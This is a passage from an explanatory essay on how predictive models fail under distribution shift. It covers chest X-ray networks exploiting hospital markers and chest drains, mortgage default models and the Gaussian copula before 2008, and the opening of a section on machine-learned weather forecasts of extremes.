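Even when a model's only input is a chest X-ray, the image can also show which machine took it, how a technician marked it and whether a doctor has already treated the patient. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found that neural networks had used such signs to predict pneumonia, COVID-19 and collapsed lungs. The networks scored well on held-out images because those images contained the same signs.

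### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were attached to 34.2% of the 42,396 images from Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% of the 112,120 from NIH and 1.0% of the 3,807 from Indiana.

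Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. Most of its images came from portable machines, which staff take to inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. But part of the difference came from the software that labeled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports, which counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

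The team fitted the same type of neural network to images from NIH, to images from Mount Sinai, and to both together. It then measured the AUC on patients whose images it had not used for fitting:

| Fitted on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
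| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the network fitted to both did about as well as the network fitted to that hospital alone. The larger dataset had therefore not made it better at recognizing pneumonia there, despite its AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set. Zech and colleagues also tried a rule that ignored the image and gave every patient the average pneumonia rate of their hospital. This rule had an AUC of 0.861 on the same test set.

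### How pooling turns the hospital into a predictor

The network could use the difference in rates only if the image itself showed which hospital it came from, because the hospital was not given as an input. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals.

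Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. The team divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and the network identified NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty in an average of 36 of them. That number may be too high, because the network's value for each region also reflects the area around it, but it suggests that the differences between hospitals' images were spread over the whole image. They could come from the machine's settings or the hospital's file compression.

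Once the image identifies the hospital, the hospital's pneumonia rate becomes useful information. Suppose that pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, and so do lungs without it. Let $\ell$ be the appearance of the lungs, $s$ the hospital and $r_s$ its pneumonia rate. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of pneumonia:

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid \ell,s)}{P(y=0\mid \ell,s)}=\frac{p(\ell\mid y=1)}{p(\ell\mid y=0)}\times\frac{r_s}{1-r_s}.$$

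The last factor is 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, a ratio of about 43. An NIH patient with a lung shadow that is five times as common with pneumonia as without it has a 5.7% risk of pneumonia. A Mount Sinai patient whose lungs have an appearance five times as common without pneumonia as with it has a 9.4% risk. Ranking the patient with healthier-looking lungs as higher risk is therefore correct in the pooled data, and fitting a network to those data pushes it toward that ranking. Within one hospital, the last factor is the same for every patient and doesn't affect the ranking.

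A hypothetical example with two hospitals shows how much this adds to the AUC. Each hospital supplies 1,000 images, and at both, a sign in the lungs is present in 70% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without pneumonia.

| | Images with pneumonia | AUC from hospital alone | AUC from lung sign alone | AUC from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 360 of 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
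| Hospital B | 40 of 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 400 of 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

For the pooled figure of 0.75, let $a$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from hospital A, here 360/400 or 0.9, and $b$ the share of the other images that do, here 640/1,600 or 0.4. A rule that ranks every image from A above every image from B has

$$\text{AUC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\tfrac12(1+a-b)=0.75.$$

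With the real pneumonia rates and sizes of the two test sets, the same formula gives 0.86 for Mount Sinai and NIH, close to the measured 0.861.

Suppose a third hospital uses the model that combines the lung sign with signs of the hospital. If half of its images resemble A's and half resemble B's, regardless of who is ill, the AUC is 0.60. That is worse than the 0.70 from the lung sign alone, because the hospital signs now change patients' ranking for reasons unrelated to illness. If all its images resemble B's, the hospital signs are the same for every patient and the AUC stays at 0.70. Using the hospital signs can therefore worsen the ranking at one new hospital and not at another, and the pooled model's score of 0.83 was too high for both.

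Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the imbalance. They drew five samples, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every sample but varied the share of cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
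| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

There is strong evidence that greater imbalance in either direction raised the internal AUC, as the explanation predicts. The fall in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval is 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest Indiana AUC and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced sample.

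The network trained on the pooled images also had a higher AUC in Indiana, 0.815, than either single-hospital network, even though it relied on signs of the hospital. It was trained on more images, and the Indiana images, all from outpatients, may have varied little in the features that distinguished Mount Sinai from NIH. Based on the point estimates, the pooled network was the best of the three for a hospital in Indiana, but the hospital would have been wrong to expect an AUC of 0.93.

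Building a model for just one hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, without a mistake. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the images.

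### COVID-19 images from separate sources

In the first months of the pandemic, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public, so many developers took their positive images from one source and their negative ones from another. In the notation above, $a=1$ and $b=0$, so a model can get an AUC of 1 by recognizing the source, without using any information about the lungs.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector. Its positive images were 408 X-rays from an online collection, taken mainly from figures in scientific publications and from websites. Its negative images came from the 112,120 NIH images that Zech's team had also used. The networks did well on held-out images from these two sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from the region of Valencia in Spain.

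The Valencia dataset was supposed to be better because its positive and negative images came from the same region and the same research team had published both. But the negative images came from a single hospital, and the positive ones came from several hospitals in a different period. Networks that DeGrave and his co-authors trained on the Valencia images also did well on held-out Valencia images and poorly on the first dataset.

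A model can fail an external test for other reasons, and the team checked some of them. Images chosen for publication probably show obvious disease, whereas a patient in Valencia could have a positive laboratory test and clear lungs. But the performance gap remained when the team counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. It also remained with simpler models, including a logistic regression. That regression used 1,024 features that a network had computed from the image, so a doctor could not have learned much from its short formula.

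The team made saliency maps to find out what the networks had used. These maps explain a prediction after it is made by assigning each pixel a share of it. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the left–right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. In one COVID-19 image, only the diaphragm was highlighted.

The researchers then trained a pair of image-generating networks, one to alter negative X-rays until they could pass for positive ones and the other to do the reverse. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the markers and the brightness along the borders. The detectors usually assigned an altered image to its new class, so the alterations must have included features the detectors used. But because the lungs and the other parts of the image changed together, the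 test couldn't determine which of those changes had affected the detectors.

Editing one feature of an X-ray at a time could show how much that feature affected the model's prediction. In one pair of images, one positive for COVID-19 and one negative, swapping the left–right markers divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had far less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

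DeGrave and his co-authors concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. Half of that performance had disappeared in the new hospitals, and they argued that part of the rest came from other cues that also worked there. Networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, in both datasets. This doesn't prove that the COVID-19 detectors relied on these cues, so the size of their contribution is uncertain. The argument about the patient's position is better supported, since the same difference appeared in both datasets and the edited images showed its effect.

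### Collapsed lungs and the drains that treat them

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to let the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, whereas the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be faint.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that Zech had trained on the NIH images. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labeled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

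In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, so the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. As with the sepsis alerts, the model did best after a doctor had acted, but a hospital would want it to find untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill.

Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that relies on drains, unlike one that relies on hospital markers, could pass an external test at any number of hospitals. It might then fail, as Zech and colleagues had warned, in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain.

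The radiologist found the problem by reviewing errors, without an explanation of how the network worked. A simple program also came close to finding it. The program grouped the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal features and compared the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the group with few errors and 17% of those in the group with many, but a person still had to look at the images to recognize this difference.

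### Beer, refried beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained neural networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans, which no radiologist would look for in an X-ray. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of joint disease. According to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an article from Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, the networks reached "surprising levels of accuracy". *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article by another author, calls the accuracy for refried beans moderate.

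The networks' moderate accuracy may have come partly from signs of where each X-ray was taken, since diets vary by region. A separate paper by the group, in the SPIE digital library, describes a network that could predict which clinical center a knee image came from. The networks could also predict the year of the X-ray. Some of the accuracy may instead have come from the patients themselves, because bones give some indication of age, sex and build, which are all related to what people drink.

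The researchers had only marginal success in removing the misleading cues. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when they prevented a network from learning one cue, it would learn another that it had not used before. This matters for anyone who hopes to discover new medical signs with a network. If a study had reported that knee X-rays predict a plausible disease with the same accuracy, readers might well have accepted a biological explanation.

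### Attempts to remove the cues

The most common advice is to test a model at other hospitals. In Zech and colleagues' study, the AUC was significantly lower at the other hospital in three of five comparisons, and the COVID-19 detectors would have looked excellent without such a test. But testing at other hospitals detects only cues that differ between hospitals, so it would miss a model's reliance on chest drains. Testing separately on the patients who matter most, such as those without a drain, would detect that problem at the original hospital.

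Another approach is to balance the data so that the cue no longer predicts the disease. This worked in the experiment with equal pneumonia rates, where the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) balanced images by whether they showed a drain, and found that drains had caused much of the apparent sex bias in models that detect collapsed lungs. The models had performed differently for men and women, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once drains were equally common in the comparison.

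Balancing requires knowing the cue and having a label for it. The large CheXpert collection has no labels for chest drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a network to find them, using a subset that other researchers had labeled. The network's AUC was 0.84 on 60 test images, and the study discarded every image for which the network's prediction was uncertain. Balancing is impossible if one source has only positive images and the other only negative ones, as in the first COVID-19 dataset. Interviewed for the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek therefore recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images.

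Keeping only the lungs in an X-ray removes markers, arrows and shoulders, but it leaves differences in contrast or sharpness and any chest drain within the lung area. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying the images. Their maps of what influenced the network highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, yet results still differed between internal and external data. *Mask of Truth*, a study that hid different parts of medical images, points out that such maps can highlight the correct region even when the network uses the wrong feature within it.

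Training on images from more hospitals may help, as the pooled network's result in Indiana suggests, but it doesn't always. *When More is Less* (2023) tested this on four chest X-ray collections and nine diagnoses. In 43% of the settings, adding a second hospital's images lowered accuracy for whichever group the model served worst, even though the test included patients from that second hospital. Balancing the combined data helped in some cases but not others.

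How people collect images may matter more than how many they collect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative COVID-19 cases in COVIDx, a popular collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The result for the curated collections is encouraging, although testing specific properties can't rule out cues that nobody thought to test.

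### Medical image models of 2025 and 2026

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which learn from images and text and can answer questions about an X-ray in words. They often start from a general model trained on a very large dataset. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a cue learned by such a model can pass into every diagnostic tool built on it.

Studies still find signs that chest X-ray models use cues from the hospital. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) fitted simple classifiers to successive layers of MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. They found patterns consistent with the use of scanner noise in the early layers and of chest drains in the later ones. The final classifiers had a high AUC but poor calibration.

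A model can also use one disease as a cue for another. *RoentMod* describes a program that edits a disease into a normal chest X-ray. Adding one disease also raised existing models' predictions for others. Some of the increase could be legitimate, because different diseases can look similar on an X-ray, but the models may also have learned which diagnoses tend to occur together.

Vision-language models can also take cues from the text. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the standard medical question sets overstates how much these models use the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared image-and-text models with language models that received no image, and included models released as recently as April 2026. A benchmark score can therefore be misleading even if every X-ray in it comes from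 a new hospital. Average scores can also hide failures on particular diagnoses, as *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found by measuring accuracy separately for each one.

When a model writes out its reasoning, the cue it used may appear in the text. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports a case in which its model wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung and, when asked for evidence, cited the chest drain. A radiologist who reads that answer can dismiss the diagnosis. A missed collapsed lung is harder to catch this way, because the report may contain no claim for the radiologist to question.

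## Mortgage default models before the 2008 financial crisis

From 2007, US homeowners stopped paying their mortgages in far greater numbers than banks, investors and credit rating agencies had expected. These institutions had relied on two kinds of model. A default model estimated the chance that one borrower would stop paying. A second model, often a Gaussian copula, estimated how many loans in a large pool would fail together. Both were short formulas, so they are a good test of the idea that readable models are safe. The default models were typically regressions on a few familiar facts about the borrower and the loan, and the simplest copula had one parameter for dependence, which users had to choose.

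The two types of model could fail independently. The default models predicted too few defaults on average, and a copula could misestimate the probability of a disastrous year even when the average was right.

### A default model that passed its first test

The worst losses came from subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit histories. A lender can keep such a loan or securitize it, which means selling it to investors as part of a pool. The securitized share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

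In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), Rajan, Seru and Vig built a logistic regression similar to the model used by the rating agency Standard & Poor's. They fitted it to 267,511 securitized subprime loans issued between 1997 and 2000. The model predicted default within two years, using inputs that included the borrower's FICO score (a standard credit score), the loan's size relative to the house's value, the interest rate, and whether the borrower had fully documented their income and assets.

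They also ran a control test within the early period, on loans with little or no documentation. A version of the model fitted to loans from 1997 and 1998 predicted defaults on loans from 1999. The actual default rate was 11.0%, and the average prediction was 0.9 percentage points too low, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The result for 2000 was similar. A bank that ran this kind of test on later loans at the time would have had good reason to trust the model.

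The team then applied the unchanged 1997–2000 formula to loans from the next six years. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors that Rajan and his co-authors report.

| Year of loan | Average FICO score | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
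| 2005 | 639 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

Borrowers' rising credit scores lowered the model's predictions, but the actual default rate in 2006 was more than four times the predicted rate. Falling house prices cannot explain the errors for loans issued up to 2004, because national prices were still higher two years after lenders issued those loans. By the end of 2003, a bank could already have seen that the model had missed a quarter of the defaults on loans issued in 2001, though it might have blamed the 2001 recession.

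### Information that lenders stopped collecting

A loan officer who talks to an applicant may learn that the person's job is insecure, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Rajan and colleagues call this soft information, because an outsider can't verify it. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to spend time collecting it, but investors who buy a loan see only the recorded facts and pay the same price whether or not the lender collected the soft information.

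Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want loans of the same size on similar houses. Eighty have a 5% risk of default, and the other 20, who are about to lose their jobs, have a 40% risk. A careful lender interviews everyone and rejects the 20, so its records show a 5% default rate for such applicants. A lender that plans to sell its loans skips the interviews and accepts all 100. The default rate is now $0.8\times5\%+0.2\times40\%=12\%$, although no applicant has become riskier and every input to the model is the same.

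Several findings fit this account. In 1997 the credit score and relative loan size explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates between loans. By 2006 they explained about 50%, so lenders were probably using little else to set the rate. The published version of the paper, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default. The model used the interest rate as an input, and the rate had carried information about the loan officer's judgment, just as doctors' orders carried information about doctors' judgment in the sepsis alert.

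The errors were also largest among borrowers with low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of their houses, for whom soft information should matter most. For the loans of 2001, a model refitted each year missed about as many defaults among borrowers with full documentation as among those without it. For the loans of 2006, the average error was 9.8 percentage points with full documentation and 20.1 without it. Both groups lived largely in the same neighborhoods, so local house prices are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

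Rajan and his co-authors considered other explanations, including the possibility that the cheaper funds lenders got by selling loans had made riskier borrowers profitable. But a lender that knew it was taking on riskier borrowers would have charged them more, which should have widened the spread of interest rates among borrowers with the same credit score. The spread shrank instead, especially at low scores.

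In the fitted model, a larger loan relative to the house's value slightly raised the predicted risk for borrowers with full documentation, as one would expect, but slightly *lowered* it for those without. Rajan and colleagues suggest that lenders had screened the borrowers without full documentation most carefully, so the ones who got large loans were unusually sound. The interest rate, which rises with relative loan size, may also have absorbed part of the effect. If the screening explanation is right, the coefficient resembles the asthma rule, because extra care had made a risky group look safe. A reader of the formula could have asked what would happen when the care stopped, but the effect was easy to overlook because an extra ten percentage points of relative loan size lowered the odds of default by only about 5%.

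### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation fitted to past behavior may no longer hold when a policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. For example, a museum that finds visitors almost never touch the paintings might dismiss its guards to save money. Its records would be accurate, but only for visitors who knew that guards were watching.

As lenders began to sell more of their loans, they screened applicants less carefully, so borrowers with the same recorded information became more likely to default. Default models contributed to this by letting investors use a formula to value thousands of loans and buy them without meeting a borrower. These purchases removed the lenders' reason to look beyond the formula's inputs. Many firms responding to prices caused this change, whereas Google had disrupted its flu estimates by changing its own search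 engine.

Rajan and colleagues conclude that collecting a longer history is likely to make the problem worse, because it mixes data from periods with different incentives. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, found some evidence against this. They used records of millions of mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders had kept. Logistic regressions fitted to a mix of good and bad economic years were generally more stable than those fitted to a single year.

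Kiefer and Mayock mainly wanted to see whether default models also fail without a securitization boom. They fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in each of the other years. A logistic regression fitted to the home-purchase loans of 2006 predicted 37% too few defaults for 2007. Loan sales to private pools then collapsed, but the models remained unstable. A regression fitted to 2009 loans predicted 42% too many defaults for 2015, even when they supplied the actual later changes in house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates.

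Random forests usually did worse than the logistic regression. This is weak evidence against flexible methods in general, because the comparison counted predicted defaults and the forests classified loans without estimating probabilities. But it does suggest that the logistic regression did not fail because its form was too simple.

Kiefer and Mayock find the securitization explanation unsatisfying because the models also failed in years when private securitization barely existed. They think the relationship between a borrower's recorded information and later misfortunes, such as a fall in the house's value, changes with the economy. Their results make it hard to treat securitization as the only cause. But lenders became much stricter after 2008, which could have produced errors in the opposite direction through the same mechanism. Changes in the economy also don't explain why errors were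 already larger for loans without full documentation in 2003 and 2004.

A more direct check compares loans that lenders sold with similar loans that they kept. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, found that prime adjustable-rate mortgages, made to borrowers with good credit, became delinquent at a 30% higher rate if lenders had sold them to private pools. For subprime loans, however, the baseline estimates showed that sold loans defaulted less often. This counts against the idea that lenders sold off their worst subprime loans. It counts less against the argument about screening, because in the theory that Rajan and colleagues propose, a lender decides whether to interview applicants before it knows which loans it will sell, so the loans it keeps get worse too. Loans that fail within weeks may also never reach a pool, which would make the sold loans look safer.

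### How tranches divide the losses

Even with an accurate average default rate, investors could not have known how safe their securities were, because most had bought tranches rather than simple shares of a mortgage pool. A tranche is a claim with a fixed place in the order of losses.

In a simplified pool of 1,000 equal loans, where a loan in default loses its whole value, the owners of the lowest tranche bear the first losses, up to 5% of the pool. The owners of the middle tranche bear the next 10%, and the owners of the top tranche lose money only if more than 150 loans default. Owners of lower tranches receive a higher return for the extra risk. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) explain in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that this arrangement can create tranches far safer than the average loan in the pool.

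How safe they are depends on whether loans fail together. If each loan has a 5% risk of default and the outcomes are independent, about 50 of the 1,000 will default, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000\times0.05\times0.95}\approx6.9.$$

More than 150 defaults would be over 14 standard deviations above the average. The probability of this is less than $10^{-30}$, so the top tranche is practically risk-free.

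Now suppose that the default rate is 3% in nine years out of ten and 23% in the tenth, when house prices fall everywhere. The average is still 5% ($0.9\times3\%+0.1\times23\%$). But about 230 loans default in the bad year, and the top tranche loses money one year in ten.

An analyst who knows only the long-run average default rate can't distinguish these two pools. They differ in how much the annual rate varies, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points in the first pool and about 6 in the second. Measuring that variation requires many years of data. If bad years occur independently, a four-year record, the length Rajan and colleagues used for fitting, has a 66% chance of containing none. Adding a million more loans from the same four years doesn't help, because it adds no new years.

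### The Gaussian copula

A copula is a formula that combines the separate risks of several events into a probability for their joint outcomes. David Li, a mathematician working in finance, applied one to loans in "On Default Correlation: A Copula Function Approach" (*The Journal of Fixed Income*, 2000). The Rumpus' *copula mori* (2009) notes that the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2005 on a formula that had "Burned Some Big Investors".

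The simplest version of the model assigns each borrower $i$ an unseen number $A_i$, a kind of financial health, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. It has two parts:

$$A_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,M+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i.$$

$M$ is the same for every borrower and represents shared conditions, such as national house prices. $Z_i$ represents the borrower's own luck. Both are standard normal and independent of each other. The borrower defaults if $A_i$ falls below a threshold, which is set so that the overall probability of default is $p$. For $p=5\%$, the threshold is −1.645.

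The parameter $\rho$ is the correlation between any two borrowers' numbers. If it is 0, defaults are independent. If it is 1, everyone defaults together or nobody does. For a given value of $M$, the share of a very large pool that defaults is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,M}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A low $M$ therefore means a bad year. Solving for the values of $M$ at which more than 15% of the loans default gives the risk to the top tranche:

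| Correlation $\rho$ | Risk if average default is 5% | Risk if average default is 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.4% | 11.0% |
| 0.30 | 7.8% | 13.3% |

An analyst who believes that the average is 5% and the correlation 0.05 will expect the tranche to lose money about once in 440 years. If the true values are 7% and 0.10, it will lose money about once in 17 years. Both mistakes look small, and a few good years of data would not reveal either. Coval and colleagues show that dividing a pool into tranches amplifies errors in judging the underlying loans. They argue that rating agencies must have been extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and correlation to give most of these securities high ratings.

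The errors in the default model make the correlation almost irrelevant. With $\rho=0.10$, the risk for this hypothetical tranche is about 8% if the average default rate is the 7.7% predicted for 2006 loans, but 96% if it is the actual 33.2%.

Assuming a normal distribution can also understate the danger, even if an analyst estimates the average default rate and the correlation between defaults perfectly. In the pool with one bad year in ten, the average default rate is 5% and the correlation between two borrowers' defaults is only about 0.08. A Gaussian copula reproduces both figures if $\rho$ is about 0.25, but it then gives a 3% chance that more than 20% of the loans default. The true chance is almost 10%, about three times as high.

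Banks made the dependence matter even more when they bought middle tranches from many mortgage pools, combined them, and divided the result into new tranches. Many of these new securities, which were one kind of collateralized debt obligation (CDO), received the top rating.

Suppose a CDO contains 100 tranches from different pools, and all of them lose everything in the same bad year, which comes one year in ten. The chance that more than 30 tranches fail in a given year is then one in ten. An analyst who gives each tranche the correct 10% chance of failure but treats the tranches as independent would put that chance below one in 100 million.

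Investors lost confidence in highly rated securities. According to Rajan and colleagues, an index based on the cost of insuring top-rated subprime tranches fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007. Prices can fall because of fear as well as expected losses, so this figure isn't a default rate.

### The dispute over blame

In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) put much of the blame on Li's formula, writing that it had made people so much money that they largely ignored warnings about its limits. The article became well known. *The Real, and Simple, Equation That Killed Wall Street*, an opinion piece in *Scientific American*, dismissed it as an overly simple story in which clever people used mathematics to fool everyone else.

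The table above supports part of each view. The formula can represent a dangerous pool, since a high enough $\rho$ makes heavy losses common, and users are free to choose one. But its bell-shaped common factor may make extreme years rarer in the model than they are in reality. The formula also reduces a difficult question about the national housing market to one number, which a user can fill in without considering what could make everyone default at once.

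MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, drew on 114 interviews with market participants to study how banks used the formula. They describe it as part of investment banks' routines and a way for organizations to coordinate. Two banks that use the same formula can agree on a price more easily, even if neither thinks it is correct. This would help explain why the formula survived the trouble of 2005. O'Neil (2012), a data scientist, responds to their paper in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game* and praises it for drawing attention to the pressures on the people who build models inside banks. If those pressures kept a known weakness in place, making the formula easier to read would not have removed the weakness.

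Others put the main error in assumptions about house prices. Gerardi and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, found that the data available before the crisis were enough to show that a large fall in prices would sharply increase foreclosures. Analysts' reports suggest that they thought such a fall unlikely. Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* quotes a paper that examined Lehman Brothers' 2005 estimates of how subprime bonds would perform in several economic scenarios. The paper concludes that investors could make such estimates fairly accurately. On this view, the models gave reasonable estimates of the effects of a fall in prices, but their users underestimated how likely one was.

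This view overlaps with the criticism of the copula, because a low $M$ represents a nationwide fall in house prices. Someone who thinks such a fall is nearly impossible will see little reason to choose a high $\rho$.

Rajan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between the effects of house prices and changes in lending. For loans made in 2006, the formula fitted to loans from 1997–2000 had an average error of 25.5 percentage points. Refitting it to all loans up to 2005 reduced the error to 15.1 points, and adding the actual change in house prices over the following two years reduced it to 6.1. The refit to newer loans therefore accounts for about 10 points of the reduction, and house prices for about 9.

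Both corrections used information that nobody had in 2006. The outcomes of the 2005 loans were not complete until 2007, and the change in house prices had not yet happened. The remaining 6.1 points are not necessarily due to poor screening, because prices had risen for most of the years used to fit the model and the data contained little evidence about how borrowers behave when prices fall.

The formula was available for anyone to check against recent loans, but there is little sign in the protection given to investors that rating agencies did so. Rajan and colleagues compared their model's errors on pools from 2005 and 2006 with the share of each pool that had to be lost before the top-rated tranches lost money. Pools with larger errors should have had more protection, but the relation was weak at best. In November 2007, after the prices of these securities had begun to collapse, Standard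 & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%.

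## Machine-learned weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather services now use two kinds of forecasting model. Physics-based models use equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change, and these equations also hold in unprecedented weather. Learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, and the best now have smaller average errors than physics-based models. But when a heatwave or storm breaks all records, a learned model may have nothing comparable in its training data, much as the mortgage models had little data on falling house prices.

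Machine-learned and physics-based models forecast the same events, so researchers can measure how much the physical equations help. In 2025 and early 2026, two studies found that learned models performed poorly on extremes beyond their training data. Later in 2026, two others found that newer learned models forecast record heat better than the leading physics-based system.

### How each kind of model makes a forecast

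A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which combines new observations with an earlier forecast. A computer divides the atmosphere into grid cells and applies physical equations in short time steps, using approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs what meteorologists widely consider the best physics-based model. Its single high-resolution run is called HRES. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the temperature exceeds 40 °C in 10 of the 50, the forecast probability of that happening is 20%.

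A learned model replaces the equations with a network $M$. If $x(t)$ is the state of the atmosphere at time $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, the forecast is

$$\hat{x}(t+6\text{ hours})=M\big(x(t),\theta\big).$$

The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict each ERA5 state from the one six hours earlier. For a ten-day forecast, the computer runs the network 40 times, using each output as the next input. This is 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than running a leading physics-based model.

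Learned models still depend on physics-based ones for more than the ERA5 data. For example, ECMWF starts its learned ensemble from the initial state prepared for its physics-based model.

### Accuracy in ordinary weather

ECMWF began issuing machine-learned forecasts operationally in 2025, alongside its physics-based ones. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the learned system's errors were 5% to 15% lower for most variables in forecasts of up to 15 days. For rain and snow, it gave up to a day of extra warning. It also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones much better, though it tended to underestimate their strength.

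ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the learned ensemble improved on the physics-based one by up to 25% but did worse high in the atmosphere. The physics-based ensemble has also been improving. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that an upgrade in November 2024 raised its upper-air scores more than any other upgrade since 2011.

### Removing strong storms from the fitting data

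Researchers usually have to wait for an unprecedented event to test a model on one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, instead removed strong storms from the historical training data, so that such storms would be unprecedented for the model. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little compute to train.

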